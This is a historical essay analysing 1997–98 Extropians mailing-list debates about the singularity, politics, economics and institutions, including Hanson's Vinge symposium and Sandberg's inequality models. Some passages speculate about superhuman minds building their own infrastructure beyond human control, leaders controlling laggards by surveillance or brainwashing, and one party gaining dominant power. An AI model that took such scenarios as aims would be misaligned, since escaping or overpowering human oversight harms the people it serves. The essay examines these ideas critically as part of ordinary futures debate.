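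### The argument from lack of time

Clemmensen defended the complaint in a string of messages over the following eight days. Put together, they make this argument:

1. The singularity will come by 2025 at the latest. (His own forecast was 2006.)
2. Replacing the present political and economic system with a substantially different one would take longer than that.
3. The present system is good enough to get people to the singularity.
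4. Radical change would delay the singularity because of the upheaval, even if the new system turned out to be more efficient.
5. Debating libertarianism, taxes and welfare is therefore pointless.

Clemmensen had nothing against libertarians. He wrote that their philosophy might even be valid in the abstract, but that events would overtake any transition to it. He added that societies can change faster, though seldom without a great deal of "distortion and pain", and he saw no need for such rapid change when the existing arrangements would do.

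The argument about lack of time applies much better to libertarianism than to taxes and welfare. No modern country had ever abolished its state according to a plan, so 28 years might well be too short. But Bill Clinton promised to "end welfare as we know it" in 1991, and in August 1996 he signed the law that ended the main federal programme. Tax rates change more often than that. In a message that Geoff Smith, another member, quoted on the list, Clemmensen himself argued that the country should use its prosperity to raise taxes and pay off the federal debt, but he didn't think the Extropians list was the place to discuss it. So he needed a reason other than lack of time for treating everyday policy as irrelevant.

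### Inflation-adjusted years

Yudkowsky replied in under an hour that a good deal could change first. The world might go through a year of upheaval, or people might live with nanotechnology or enhanced brains for years before anyone built a fast mind. His example was using nanotechnology to make neurons signal at electronic speed, which might work or cause convulsions. He also disputed the premise about time, writing that acceleration "works both ways" because 2025 is "well into the 22nd century, in inflation-adjusted 1974 years". On that view, economies and governments would have more than enough time to change drastically.

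The joke treats years like money. A 1997 dollar bought less than a 1974 dollar, whereas a 1997 year contained more change than a 1974 year, so the calendar understates how different 2025 will be. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the pace of change doubles every 20 years. After t years it is then 2^(t/20) times the 1974 pace, and the 51 years from 1974 to 2025 add up to

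(20 / ln 2) × (2^(51/20) − 1) ≈ 140

years of change at the 1974 pace. Counted from 1974, that reaches 2114. Only 35 of those 140 years had gone by in 1997, so three quarters of the change was still to come.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the pace doubles every 40 years, the total is only 82 years and 2025 is equivalent to 2056. Yudkowsky's phrase holds only if the pace doubles about every 22 years or faster, and he had no way to check this because there is no agreed unit of change. The calculation also assumes that governments, as well as laboratories, get the extra years.

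Brian Atkins, who was launching an internet business the next day, had a simpler objection. He expected cheap computing and bandwidth to transform the economy well before anybody built a mind of human ability, and he thought politics might change too once most of the planet was online. Clemmensen had written that morning that the situation would not change significantly at all, but he immediately agreed that there would be dramatic economic changes before the singularity, and possibly political ones driven by technology. He said he only wanted the list to discuss those changes instead of philosophy "based on the current situation".

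The concession weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. In his answer to Yudkowsky the same afternoon, he said that society should try to predict the bad effects of the coming upheavals and relieve them where possible. If machines put millions of people out of work, relieving the effects means deciding who gets an income without a job and who pays for it, which is a debate about welfare and taxes. Paul Hughes made a similar point in April 1998. Clemmensen had predicted that unaugmented humans would become completely obsolete in the economy, and Hughes answered bluntly that people would not have access to nanotechnology if automation had already starved them to death.

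A member who signed as Estacado complained that as long as people believed in this "mystical" singularity, they would stay slaves of the present political system. Clemmensen replied that there was nothing mystical about extrapolating Moore's law. His reply addressed the charge of mysticism but not the concern that belief in a singularity could discourage political reform. If everyone who might reform a government believes there is too little time to finish, nobody starts, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling.

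### Doubts about the deadline and the system

Hal Finney questioned the deadline because he had noticed that predictions always put the singularity 20 to 30 years away, as they had with AI since the 1950s. He suspected that people predict wonders at that distance because they can guess about ten years ahead and have no idea what will happen beyond twenty. But he thought 20 to 30 years was long enough for society to change significantly, so he thought Clemmensen's conclusion was wrong even if his dates were right.

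Finney mentioned the film *2001*, whose lunar bases and mission to Jupiter had seemed plausible in 1968. Yudkowsky dismissed these predictions as wild optimism and said nobody had extrapolated them from past rates of progress. Finney then gave an example of someone who had extrapolated. In 1961, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine projected that the record for human speed would be infinite by 1982, but the record levelled off.

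Michael Lorrey argued that policy and military strategy had held space technology back, through opposition to nuclear propulsion, secrecy about advanced engines and laws that kept private companies out until the late 1980s. Some of his details are doubtful, but the budget history supports his argument. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975, and by 1997 nobody had beaten the speed record that the crew of Apollo 10 set in 1969. Ordinary votes on appropriations were enough to stop the rise in top speeds. Clemmensen believed that only radical political change was likely to hurry or delay the singularity by much. This is more plausible for chips, which had millions of private buyers, than it would have been for rockets, but he offered no argument for it.

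In another message, Lorrey denied that there was any deadline for reform. He argued that people living through the acceleration would always be able to see some distance ahead, so the horizon would move with them and they would never notice a singularity. Hara Ra agreed with Clemmensen that there was not enough time, even if the singularity came in 2025, and added, "Or even 2125." With a deadline 128 years away, the argument is no longer about lack of time, because politics can change greatly in that period. In the 128 years before 1997, women won the vote in nearly every country, most of the world's present states came into existence, and communist parties took power over a third of humanity and then lost much of it.

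Anton Sherwood denied that the present system was good enough to reach the singularity, and called this "the key disagreement". He thought the system was already showing strain, and expected that by 2010 at the latest people would escape into the underground economy on a large scale, governments would abandon the substance of their constitutions, or both. Another critic, JD, cited a federal debt of $5.6 trillion and said the two political parties were identical. Clemmensen answered that the system worked well compared with those of other eras and only had to survive for "a couple of decades at most".

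That low standard is the right one for his argument, because research could continue for another twenty years under an unjust or inefficient government. Sherwood needed to show that a breakdown was likely, and signs of strain are weak evidence of that.

The collapse of communism a few years earlier is a good test of the claims that changing systems takes too long and would delay research. Poland freed most of its prices on 1 January 1990, less than four months after its first non-communist government in four decades took office. The Soviet Union dissolved less than seven years after Mikhail Gorbachev's appointment. Countries can therefore replace an economic system well within 28 years, at least when the old one is failing. But Clemmensen was right to fear the upheaval. By 1997, Russia's output was around 40 percent below its 1990 level, and the number of people working in research had roughly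 halved. Poland had two bad years but was producing more in 1997 than it had under communism. The harm done by a radical change evidently depends a great deal on how people carry it out, and one purpose of arguing about economics and politics is to learn how to do it well.

### Economics as a fuzzy science

After a week of replies, Clemmensen made a different argument, which, unlike his first, didn't depend on a date. On 12 October, he wrote in *Frustration with politics explained* (Clemmensen, 1997) that his problem was with political and economic theory in general. In his view, physics, chemistry, biology and geology each start from agreed facts, whereas economics and politics are "fuzzy" sciences, like psychology and sociology, so debate in them makes little progress. He thought humanity should spend its time on technology instead, because technology would lead to greater intelligence,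 and whoever had that intelligence could work out the missing theories.

Lee Daniel Crocker started from the same facts and concluded that these subjects needed more discussion. Physics was once just as unsettled, he wrote, until people like Galileo and Newton found better ways to think about it and test it. This view of research is hard to dispute, but Clemmensen was only proposing to postpone the work. Postponement is fine for an open problem in pure mathematics. Governments, however, will keep setting taxes and fighting wars in the meantime, whether or not anyone has a good theory of either.

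Smith thought that politics was fuzzy but that economists collected data and tested hypotheses much as physicists did. As an example, he wrote that nobody needs complicated graphs to see that any intervention in a free market makes it inefficient. Most economists would disagree, because a tax on pollution can make a market more efficient, as standard textbooks explain. By presenting a disputed claim as obvious, Smith gave Clemmensen some support.

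Robin Hanson, who had just rejoined the list, raised a stronger objection to Clemmensen's position. He said that economics does have agreed facts, and that if Clemmensen knew more of them he would be much less likely to make his predictions. He argued that the kind of singularity Clemmensen expected "*is* a claim about economics", since most such forecasts are about how fast the economy will grow. So if nobody knew enough economics to say anything useful, Clemmensen didn't know enough to make his forecast.

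Hanson then spelled out the economic assumptions he took Clemmensen to be making. The first was that an innovation in visual programming would make the average programmer perhaps ten times as productive. The second was that the world's growth rate would respond very strongly to this and to the size of the web, but only above a threshold that nobody had yet reached, and that the response would stay strong through many orders of magnitude of growth. Without such a response, the gain would be small. If writing software takes up 2 percent of the world's output, making programmers ten times as productive would free 1.8 percent of output once, or roughly half a year's growth at 1990s rates.

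Clemmensen's reply to Estacado, that he was only extrapolating Moore's law, would not have been enough here, because Moore's law is about transistors, and getting from cheap transistors to a transformed world takes further assumptions about what people will do with them. He returned to Hanson's economics in July 1998, in a discussion of what could be known about the world after a singularity. He called a paper of Hanson's well reasoned, but objected that it started from unsupported assumptions about how the superintelligence would be organised and what it would want. That is a reasonable doubt about applying economics to superhuman minds, but it doesn't affect Hanson's point about the growth needed to produce them.

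Hanson could also have taken his objection further. Clemmensen's premises about how long reform takes, how well the present system works and what upheaval does to research are all claims about politics and economics. If those fields contain no reliable knowledge, Clemmensen couldn't know that any of these premises was true. But Hanson was defending the study of economic growth, on which he published a paper the following June, so a reader could accept everything he wrote and still want fewer messages about welfare.

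Clemmensen did allow two kinds of political message. People could discuss measures that affected the pace of research in the short term, such as a ban on work on faster computers or a law against strong cryptography. They could also discuss how to influence what humanity's successors would be like. He thought a message arguing that individualism is good was useless, but one about how to guide the new civilisation towards individualism might be useful.

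These exceptions cover most of politics. Eight days later, the Justice Department took Microsoft to court for making computer manufacturers install its web browser along with Windows. Judging whether the case would speed up or slow down software development required the economics that Clemmensen distrusted. People also have to decide whether individualism is good before they guide anyone towards it, so they need the supposedly useless messages first.

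### Opponents who believe the forecasts

Julio Vaquer agreed that messages to the list should be about technology, but wanted Extropians to talk politics with everyone else. He accepted that the singularity might make today's economics moot once it arrived, but he worried about the time before it. Extropians had no serious enemies, he wrote, because outsiders ignored their predictions or made fun of them. There might be bans on single technologies such as cloning or encryption, but nobody had yet organised against the future as a whole. As the ideas spread, some people would start to believe the predictions and organise to stop the research by force, and many of them would accept a dark age as the result. He did not predict this, but he would not rule it out, and he recommended winning over friends, family and colleagues first.

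Politicians did impose or propose bans on single technologies that year. In March 1997, less than two weeks after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep, Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning humans. In September, a House committee approved a bill that would have outlawed the sale of encryption products that didn't give police a way to decrypt the data, but it never became law.

These cases suggest that a government can be too slow to reform itself but quick enough to obstruct a technology. Replacing an economic system takes hundreds of laws and the cooperation of millions of people, while a single signature can stop work on one technology, at least where that work is publicly funded and in one country. Vaquer's fear is therefore compatible with Clemmensen's belief that there was no time to change the system.

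The opposition Vaquer described could organise in time only if people took the forecasts seriously several years before the singularity. He guessed that the singularity would not come until the next century, which left time for this. But he acknowledged that there would be no organised enemies if it came in 2006 and surprised nearly everyone. His remedy of telling more people about the forecasts may recruit supporters, but by his own account, belief in the forecasts also creates opponents.

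He also assumed that these opponents would be outsiders with no sympathy for the research. Porter's message from ten days earlier suggests otherwise. Porter believed the forecast, wanted the outcome, and was trying to speed up the design of an assembler, but he wondered whether it was wise to hasten a technology that could produce a planet-killing device smaller than a bacterium.

Eric Watt Forste shared Vaquer's fear and said it was probably what made his own political opinions feel urgent. The only serious long-term threat he could see was other people, specifically those in government, because any effective opposition would end up working through government. He thought things would turn out fine as long as nobody succeeded in using massive organised force to change how others behave, but said that such force was unfortunately the norm on this planet.

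Forste was probably right that opponents would turn to government, since it can fine and imprison people, unlike a protest group. But he called government the only serious threat, and others in the discussion had named several more. Porter worried about runaway nanomachines as well as weapons. Yudkowsky gave combined odds that large investments would lead to either the singularity or the death of the world, and didn't say how likely each was. Anyone who takes those dangers seriously will see some protection in the power Forste feared, and may want a government that can stop people from doing things.

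### Politics after the singularity

A week earlier, Forste had asked why economics and politics should become irrelevant even after the singularity. Forste expected superhuman minds to need scarce physical resources, so much of present economics would still apply to them. They would probably also be able to coerce one another, and would develop institutions to limit this. Yudkowsky answered that such minds using present economics would be like NASA using Aristotle's physics, or at best Newton's. They could work out their own economic theory, and he was busy with his program architectures. The comparison concedes a good deal, because NASA does plan most of its flights with Newton's physics, and it was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. (The next day, Forste was arguing with Erik Moeller about what causes monopolies, so two days after Clemmensen complained about such arguments, the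 same thread contained another one.)

Smith worried about what kind of politics would survive. Clemmensen had written of breaking through to a new economy with superintelligence and almost unlimited wealth, which Smith found utopian. Smith asked how Clemmensen knew that there would be no oppressive government afterwards. He also asked whether superintelligences were libertarian by nature, and thought it arrogant to assume so. He imagined a mystical cult that sells flowers at airports, spends the money on becoming superhuman, merges into a single enormous mind and forces everybody else to join it. He claimed only that nobody could rule this out, not that it was likely, and concluded that people should start now to create the future they wanted.

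But if we can't rule anything out, we also can't tell whether abolishing a tax in 1998 would make the cult more or less likely. Smith's conclusion requires a connection between present institutions and later ones. His story contains one, though he didn't draw attention to it. The cult wins because it can raise money freely and buy the technology before anyone stops it. Laws determine who may buy a dangerous technology, and people can change those laws in much less than 28 years.

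Clemmensen replied that he had "no clue" about the politics of a superintelligence. He thought the singularity might well be a catastrophe that made all current politics moot. He would be happy to hear any plan Smith had for steering it towards a particular outcome, but he didn't think radical changes to the existing system were relevant. This was a fair challenge, and Smith's message contained no such plan.

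Clemmensen then defended his own decision to keep designing better network equipment instead of retiring. If he was wrong and no singularity came soon, people would still benefit from the equipment. The same reasoning supports politics. If no singularity comes, people will still benefit from better laws, and if it comes in 2025, they will have benefited until then. Clemmensen may well have done more good with network switches than he could have with speeches, and a small mailing list was unlikely to change the tax code. Those would have been good reasons for him to stay out of politics, but they are unrelated to the singularity.

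### Calendar time

Clemmensen and Yudkowsky agreed that technology was accelerating. Their disagreement depends on whether institutions speed up with it or keep their 1997 pace. Suppose a reform begun in October 1997 needs 45 years at that pace, which was Ogburn's shortest lag for accident law. If institutions don't speed up, the reform is finished in 2042, long after Clemmensen's latest date. If they speed up along with everything else, and the pace again doubles every 20 years, it takes about 27 years and is finished at the end of 2024, just before that date.

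Most reforms probably combine work that speeds up with work that doesn't. Suppose that 35 of the 45 years are spent persuading people, which gets quicker as ideas spread faster, and the other ten are spent on elections, drafting and setting up offices, which do not get quicker. The reform then takes about 33 years and arrives in 2030, so even a fairly small part that does not speed up is enough to make it miss the deadline.

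Yudkowsky offered no evidence that governments speed up, and he can't have meant that they keep up with chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so chips made more than 8,000 years of progress at the 1974 pace between 1974 and 1997. In those 23 years the United States kept the same two parties and almost the same constitution. Even individuals lag, and Mark Crosby remarked in the same thread that people's ability to use bandwidth had not kept pace with computing power.

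Clemmensen's evidence for calendar time was direct democracy. He wrote to Smith that technology already made it possible, along with real-time access to every function of government, but that neither was likely because the system didn't require it: "inertia wins." JD objected that the Constitution does not permit direct democracy. This helps explain the inertia more than it refutes Clemmensen, since the framers deliberately made the Constitution hard to change. A bigger weakness is that, as with Ogburn's compensation laws, the change may not have been due yet, since it is far from clear that most people wanted to vote on everything. Direct votes on laws also don't require computers, since Californians have been able to pass state laws this way since 1911.

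The history of constitutional amendments doesn't fit either man's view. In 1971, the states took 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. The next amendment, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election, took 202 years, until 1992. The procedure was the same, so the difference came mainly from how many people wanted the change and how urgently. Clemmensen partly conceded this by making an exception to inertia for times when technology moves so fast that governments have to adapt. A singularity would be the fastest technological change in history, so his exception covers the case he was discussing.

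If institutions change mostly under pressure, people can't count on completing a planned reform by a given date, but the proposals they have already worked out become more important. The economist Milton Friedman, whose son David the Extropians read on private law, wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". In that case, the list's quarrels over libertarianism had some use even on Clemmensen's timetable, as preparation for the period of upheaval. How useful they were would depend on the length of that period, since a legislature in a hurry could act within a year, but even an amendment ratified in 100 days would come too late if the upheaval lasted only weeks, as Porter thought possible.

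## 1998: whether institutions would slow the change, split under it or help to steer it

In the summer of 1998, Robin Hanson tried to make arguments about the singularity more disciplined by asking for comments on Vernor Vinge's version of the idea. In his experience, such arguments covered too much ground to make progress on any of it. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, reported that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, and that thirteen had. Vinge replied to each. A two-week discussion on the Extropians list, open to anyone, began on 6 September. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, and passed on Vinge's warning that his work at school might make his replies slow or brief.

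Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone he invited. I. J. Good, Gunther Stent, Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong sent nothing. DeLong had worked at the US Treasury until 1995 and knew more about how quickly governments act than most of the others on the list. Those who did write were mainly scientists, programmers, philosophers and novelists, but several of them discussed institutions because Vinge had said so little about them. They asked how firms, laws and habits would affect the singularity itself, whereas the quarrel of October 1997 had been over whether politics mattered before a singularity.

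### Money, partners and friction

Max More's comment, "Singularity Meets Economy", questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly once machines reached human ability and that everything would then change within weeks at most. More was sure that machines would match us, which most people Vinge talked to doubted, but he didn't see why the next step should be easy. A very fast mind of human quality would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for the results of its experiments. Scientists can already get much of the effect of faster thinking by dividing a problem among many people, but cognitive scientists had not yet raised human intelligence that way.

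He thought the second assumption came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. To change the world, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would speed up the economy a little, but would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. A handful of such minds would hardly matter. If they arose from a closer integration of people and machines, which More thought likeliest, they might soon be common, and change would then be fast but still continuous. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. (The surge reappears in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a later dialogue between More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but there it is one of three kinds of singularity rather than an alternative to one.)

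More's evidence was that firms had used computers for decades and had only recently begun to get visibly more productive, as they reorganised their work around the machines. The figures support him. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 2.5 percent in the late 1990s. The economic historian Paul David had found a similar delay with electricity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the big gains in factory productivity came roughly forty years later, in the 1920s, after owners had replaced buildings laid out around a steam engine and its drive shafts. That delay is close to Ogburn's shortest lag for accident law.

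Both delays happened because existing organisations had to change, which a new firm does not have to do. Amazon, for example, designed its business around computers from the start. It sold its first book in 1995 and had sales of $610 million in 1998. A superintelligence might likewise found its own companies, staffed with minds as fast as itself, instead of persuading old ones to change.

During the discussion, Nick Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would let people upload human minds and run them on extremely fast computers in the first half of the twenty-first century, without a breakthrough in software. He cited Eric Drexler's sketch of a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. To an upload running a million times as fast as a person, a supplier who answered the next day would seem to take about 2,700 years. Such a mind would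 have a strong reason to do without human suppliers. Max More had allowed for something like this when he said physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. His surge therefore depends on which inventions come first, and nobody on the list could predict that.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, also expected resistance. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning a term in the equation that works against the growth. He had in mind glitches, power failures and, above all, other people. He thought a few people might advance beyond everyone else's view, but they would still need physical protection from an envious and outraged humanity, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity whenever they wanted physical power. He also thought most people would barely notice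 that anyone had left, which is hard to reconcile with their being outraged.

Whether a resistive term works depends on how it grows. In Yudkowsky's doubling model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If *s* is the speed as a multiple of its starting value, the equation is

s′ = s²/4.

If friction reduces speed by 12.5 percent a year, half the initial growth rate, the equation becomes s′ = s²/4 − s/8, and speed still becomes infinite after about five and a half years. To prevent this, the resistance has to grow faster than *s*² does. With s′ = (s²/4)(1 − s/1000), speed levels off at a thousand times its starting value, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But it reaches five hundred times its starting value in about four years, which for a legislature would be almost the same as a singularity.

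Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing would become infinite, and he had never claimed it would. He disagreed that the new minds would remain dependent on the rest of society, since he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. In that case, Benford's outraged majority would have power over them only until they finished their first power stations and factories. Vinge conceded to More that a slow transition would be much safer, and said he hoped for one.

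### Social shear

On the second day of the discussion, Hal Finney (1998) suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could take them in, because people are naturally conservative and have so much invested in existing technology. An invention that nobody has adopted adds nothing to output, so economists would see only modest growth and might miss what was happening. Meanwhile some people would race ahead, others would hang back, and a third group would try to hold everyone together. Finney called this "social shear", after the strain inside a material when neighbouring layers slide at different speeds, and added that "shear strain often resolves itself catastrophically".

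Hanson answered that "this is the way economic growth has been for a long time". He said there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbed them had long limited growth.

That is a good answer to the claim that unused ideas would put us into a new kind of economy. It doesn't address the shear, because a society can absorb inventions at a steady average rate while some of its members absorb nearly all of them. Past growth was also sometimes violent. In 1876, Japan's modernising government abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. The next year many of them revolted, and the new conscript army took about eight months to defeat them. Finney's three groups are all present here. Institutions survived, but a government trying to catch up with foreign technology had imposed the change and could set its pace.

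Hanson's reassurance would hold if the spread of new technology sped up as much as its arrival, because acceleration would then not increase the shear between the leaders and the slowest adopters. Suppose an important new technology arrives every five years and takes twenty years to reach the slowest adopters, which leaves them four technologies behind the leaders. If one arrives every year and still takes twenty years to spread, they are twenty behind. If one arrives every year but spreads in four years, they are still only four behind.

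### When differences grow

Anders Sandberg had been working on this comparison since February. A member called den Otter had told the list that unless transhumanists organised, "the powers that be will crush us like worms" at the singularity, and only some of the rich and powerful would survive it. In reply, Sandberg set up a small model. There are N players, and the technology of player n, written Yₙ, changes according to

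Yₙ′ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ).

Here k is the rate at which every player's own technology grows, l is how easily technology spreads, m is how much a player loses by sharing, and N is the number of players. Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows that the gap between them grows at the rate k − lmN. When a player loses nothing by sharing, as when somebody puts a result on the internet, m is zero and the gap grows at the rate k, however much the leaders give away. The gap shrinks only if lmN is greater than k, which means that the leaders must slow themselves down. Sandberg thought that players were losing less by sharing and that growth was already fast, so he expected gaps to widen exponentially. He found some hope in a larger N, because having more players does more to average out the differences.

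He was measuring the absolute gap, however. Under the same equations, the relative gap always shrinks. The average level grows at the rate k + lN(1 − m), and the gap as a fraction of that average shrinks at the rate lN, whatever sharing costs. Take two players at levels 2 and 1, with k at 5 percent a year, l at 2 percent and free sharing. After 50 years they are at about 141 and 129. The absolute gap is twelve times as large, but the leader's advantage has fallen from 100 percent to 9 percent. For most purposes, including war, the relative gap matters more.

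Sandberg described a more worrying process in words than in his equations. He imagined somebody using enhanced intelligence to earn the money for better enhancements, pulling ever further ahead of a slightly less bright neighbour. In that story the leader's growth *rate* rises, whereas k is the same for everybody in the model. If growth is proportional to the square of a player's level, as in Yudkowsky's model, and nobody shares, then a player who starts with twice the technology of another reaches infinity when the other has only doubled. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviewed many such models and found that even small increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. The important question about both inequality and speed is therefore whether each gain makes the next one easier.

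In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Sandberg looked at what evens out differences in practice. Trade does, because even a very advanced group gains by specialising and buying the rest from a less advanced one, and it then has an interest in teaching its partners. Open publication does too. Scientists can read results to which they contributed nothing, and since nobody loses knowledge by sharing it, free riders do little harm. (He noted that researchers in poor countries often couldn't afford the journals, which he expected the internet to improve.)

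His best example was the mobile phone. Swedes called it the *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because in the 1980s almost nobody but the rich had one. By 1998 phones were so common in Sweden that owning one had lost its social meaning. Nearly half of Swedes had a subscription by then, compared with about one person in twenty worldwide. By 2010 there were about three subscriptions for every four people on Earth, many of them in places that had never had landlines, so the phone is an even better example than he knew. But it is also an easy example, because a phone gets more useful as other people buy one, and its maker wants as many customers as possible. Someone whose machine is better than anyone else's at winning wars or trading shares has a strong reason to keep it private.

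Specialisation was another limit on runaway leaders. As knowledge grows, a project needs experts in more fields, so a group must be above a minimum size to keep advancing on its own. Sandberg guessed that this size lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This conflicts with Clemmensen's spike, which one person could start, and with the idea of a dominant technology, which gives its first owner practically unlimited power. Sandberg argued that to dominate, the owner must be so far ahead that no rival can develop a counter in time, able to detect anyone who tries, and willing to use the technology even against desperate and irrational resistance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not stop others from building them. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to emerge in the same way,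 among competing groups and early prototypes.

The minimum size is the weak point, since software could lower it. A program with the knowledge of a hundred specialists would let a small group do the work of a large one, and its owners could copy it. Sandberg admitted that enhanced intelligence would greatly speed up growth and that he couldn't tell whether it would bring people together or drive them apart.

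In February Sandberg had also considered how the leaders and the laggards would treat each other. If the laggards can't hurt the leaders, the two groups drift apart with mutual ill feeling, and leaders who no longer gain from contact will probably break it off, since they lose nothing by doing so. If the laggards can hurt them, for instance with a terror weapon that one lunatic builds from old technology, the leaders must either outrun the danger or control everyone behind them, perhaps with gnat-sized police robots or subtle brainwashing. Killing the laggards would terrify the group just below the leaders, who could see that they were next. Sandberg thought the safest arrangement was an unbroken range of players from weak to strong, so that many weaker ones could ally against the strongest. He saw a secretly planned jump ahead as the greatest threat to this arrangement, so he recommended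 that the leading players demand openness from one another, which is close to an arms inspection treaty.

Vinge expected geography to matter less. New infrastructure would be so cheap and so much better that people would throw out the old kind, and poor countries would not stay behind just because they were poor. Instead there might be something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps varying from one city block to the next. He acknowledged that this implied "acute social strains". This is Finney's shear on a scale small enough for the layers to meet every day, and neither border controls nor foreign aid would reduce it.

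Two years later, Sandberg described a gap that redistributing money or rights could not close. After lecturing to first-year students, he reported that one of the most effective arguments against transhumanist ideas with them was the prospect of some people staying behind. Even if anyone with the will and ability could rise, some would stay where they were out of habit, discouragement or a considered preference for human life. He thought the considered preference was entirely legitimate. For the others he proposed education, so that people who declined would at least understand what they were turning down.

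### Accountability, coordination and firms

David Brin, another novelist with a background in physics, thought institutions were necessary for a singularity, not a brake on it. His book *The Transparent Society*, published that year, argued that openness protects people better than secrecy. In his comment he wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on mutual accountability, which requires open flows of information. Rivals check a scientist's results, newspapers check a minister and customers check a firm. He warned that if people become so suspicious of authority that they mistrust even their best institutions, western civilisation might break apart before it gets near a singularity.

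This was an attack on a good deal of Extropian thought. Brin said dreams of transcendence often come with contempt for existing society, and his latest example was the hope that encrypting every message would bring perfect freedom and privacy. Tim May wanted trades that nobody else could see, but in Brin's view nobody could correct such trades.

An example came within days of the discussion's end. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, had borrowed more than $100 billion. None of its lenders knew its positions or how much it owed the others, so the market had failed to discipline it. It took a public institution, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to bring the lenders together on 23 September, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

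Technology can nevertheless advance a long way without much accountability. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and built a hydrogen bomb within a year of the first American test. It did much worse at computers, and its planners chose to copy IBM's designs from the late 1960s, so Brin may be right about the long run. His positive argument for expecting a singularity is much weaker. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so people would need to become saner and wiser quickly to survive, and he found the alternative to a singularity "simply too awful to accept". That may be a good reason to work towards a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

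Alexander Chislenko wanted to design the new institutions in advance. He no longer expected a single point at which everything would change. He argued that people always get excited about whichever trend is about to level off, and that they had done so with population, energy and space travel before computing. As an illustration, he recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also argued that more computing power would not automatically produce better minds. If we can now model a small insect, a machine a million times as fast will give us "a lot of very fast insects". He thought the important thing was how the parts of a system work together.

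Chislenko hoped for a future that worked like a market of minds, with many different goals and no coercion, and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". To bring about the future he wanted, he called for research on contracts, game theory, alternative forms of society and secure communication. His own project, the Hypereconomy, was a response to a limitation of prices, which express an object's value as one number even though that value can vary with the situation. Software agents would exchange fuller descriptions of value, and other agents would coordinate them and settle who owned which knowledge.

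The idea is attractive, but as Hayek had argued, prices work partly because they leave so much out. If every trade came with a description of its circumstances, somebody would have to read and judge the descriptions, and traders could lie in them. Very capable software might cope with that. Chislenko also assumed that the systems people design now will shape the ones superhuman minds use later. This is plausible for a decade or two, since people still use railway gauges and computer standards that nobody would choose today, but superhuman minds could replace the systems they inherited much more easily.

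Damien Sullivan went further and argued that the superhuman systems had already arrived. His post of 13 September, one of those that Finney and colleagues contributed that month, drew on Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which only the higher zones of the galaxy allow advanced technology. He compared those zones to the West, where individuals are much like those elsewhere, but literacy, reliable contracts, secure property, a working price system and general trustworthiness let them combine into companies that can do things no member understands. No single person, for example, fully understands a Boeing 747. The chief executive of a large firm has an ordinary mind but bases decisions on more prior thinking than any one mind could do. Sullivan thought that linking brains directly would transform what it means to be a person, but that above the level of the individual it would mainly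 make the existing process more efficient, and an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

The two Koreas are strong evidence for the part about trust and contracts. They shared a language, a history and a similar standard of living before 1945, and by 1998 output per person in the South was more than ten times that in the North. But firms have not made anybody's thoughts faster. A company can put ten thousand engineers on an aircraft and still take years to design it, because the engineers have to talk to each other at human speed. That limit is exactly what Vinge expected to disappear. (Sullivan's examples also included Iridium, a satellite telephone network that opened seven weeks later and was bankrupt within ten months. He had acknowledged that a company with a stupid chief executive or wrong data can make very large mistakes.)

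Hanson agreed with Sullivan's approach. He wrote that the market already values minds of every kind by what their labour is worth, so nobody needs to understand a superior intelligence to find a place for it. A convincing case for the singularity would then start from the history of investment in computers and human skills, and identify what was about to change enough to make growth so much faster. His test is fair, but it assumes that superior intelligences will keep selling their labour in a market that people run. If their wealth and power let them rewrite the rules of property, their salaries will be a poor measure of their importance.

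### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that fast change would put society under terrible strain, and concluded that people should get through it as quickly as possible. His comment divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, which he called the Horizon, people or machines slightly beyond human ability speed up progress. Wealth grows erratically, "social fabrics rupture", and the threat of war with nanotechnology makes nuclear annihilation "look sane". This stage could last a generation. In the second, a machine able to improve its own program far surpasses human ability, perhaps in a fraction of a second. He argued that reaching the second stage quickly through artificial intelligence would avoid most of the Horizon and its dangers.

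He saw nothing institutions could do to make the Horizon safe. He wrote that only one intelligent species in a thousand is built to survive a long Horizon, and that humanity is too competitive to be among them. He thought any deliberate attempt to change this would make us more likely to destroy ourselves. No data support the one-in-a-thousand figure. Humanity, the only species we can examine, had by then lived with nuclear weapons for 53 years and had not used them in war since 1945. Treaties, inspections, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and luck had all helped.

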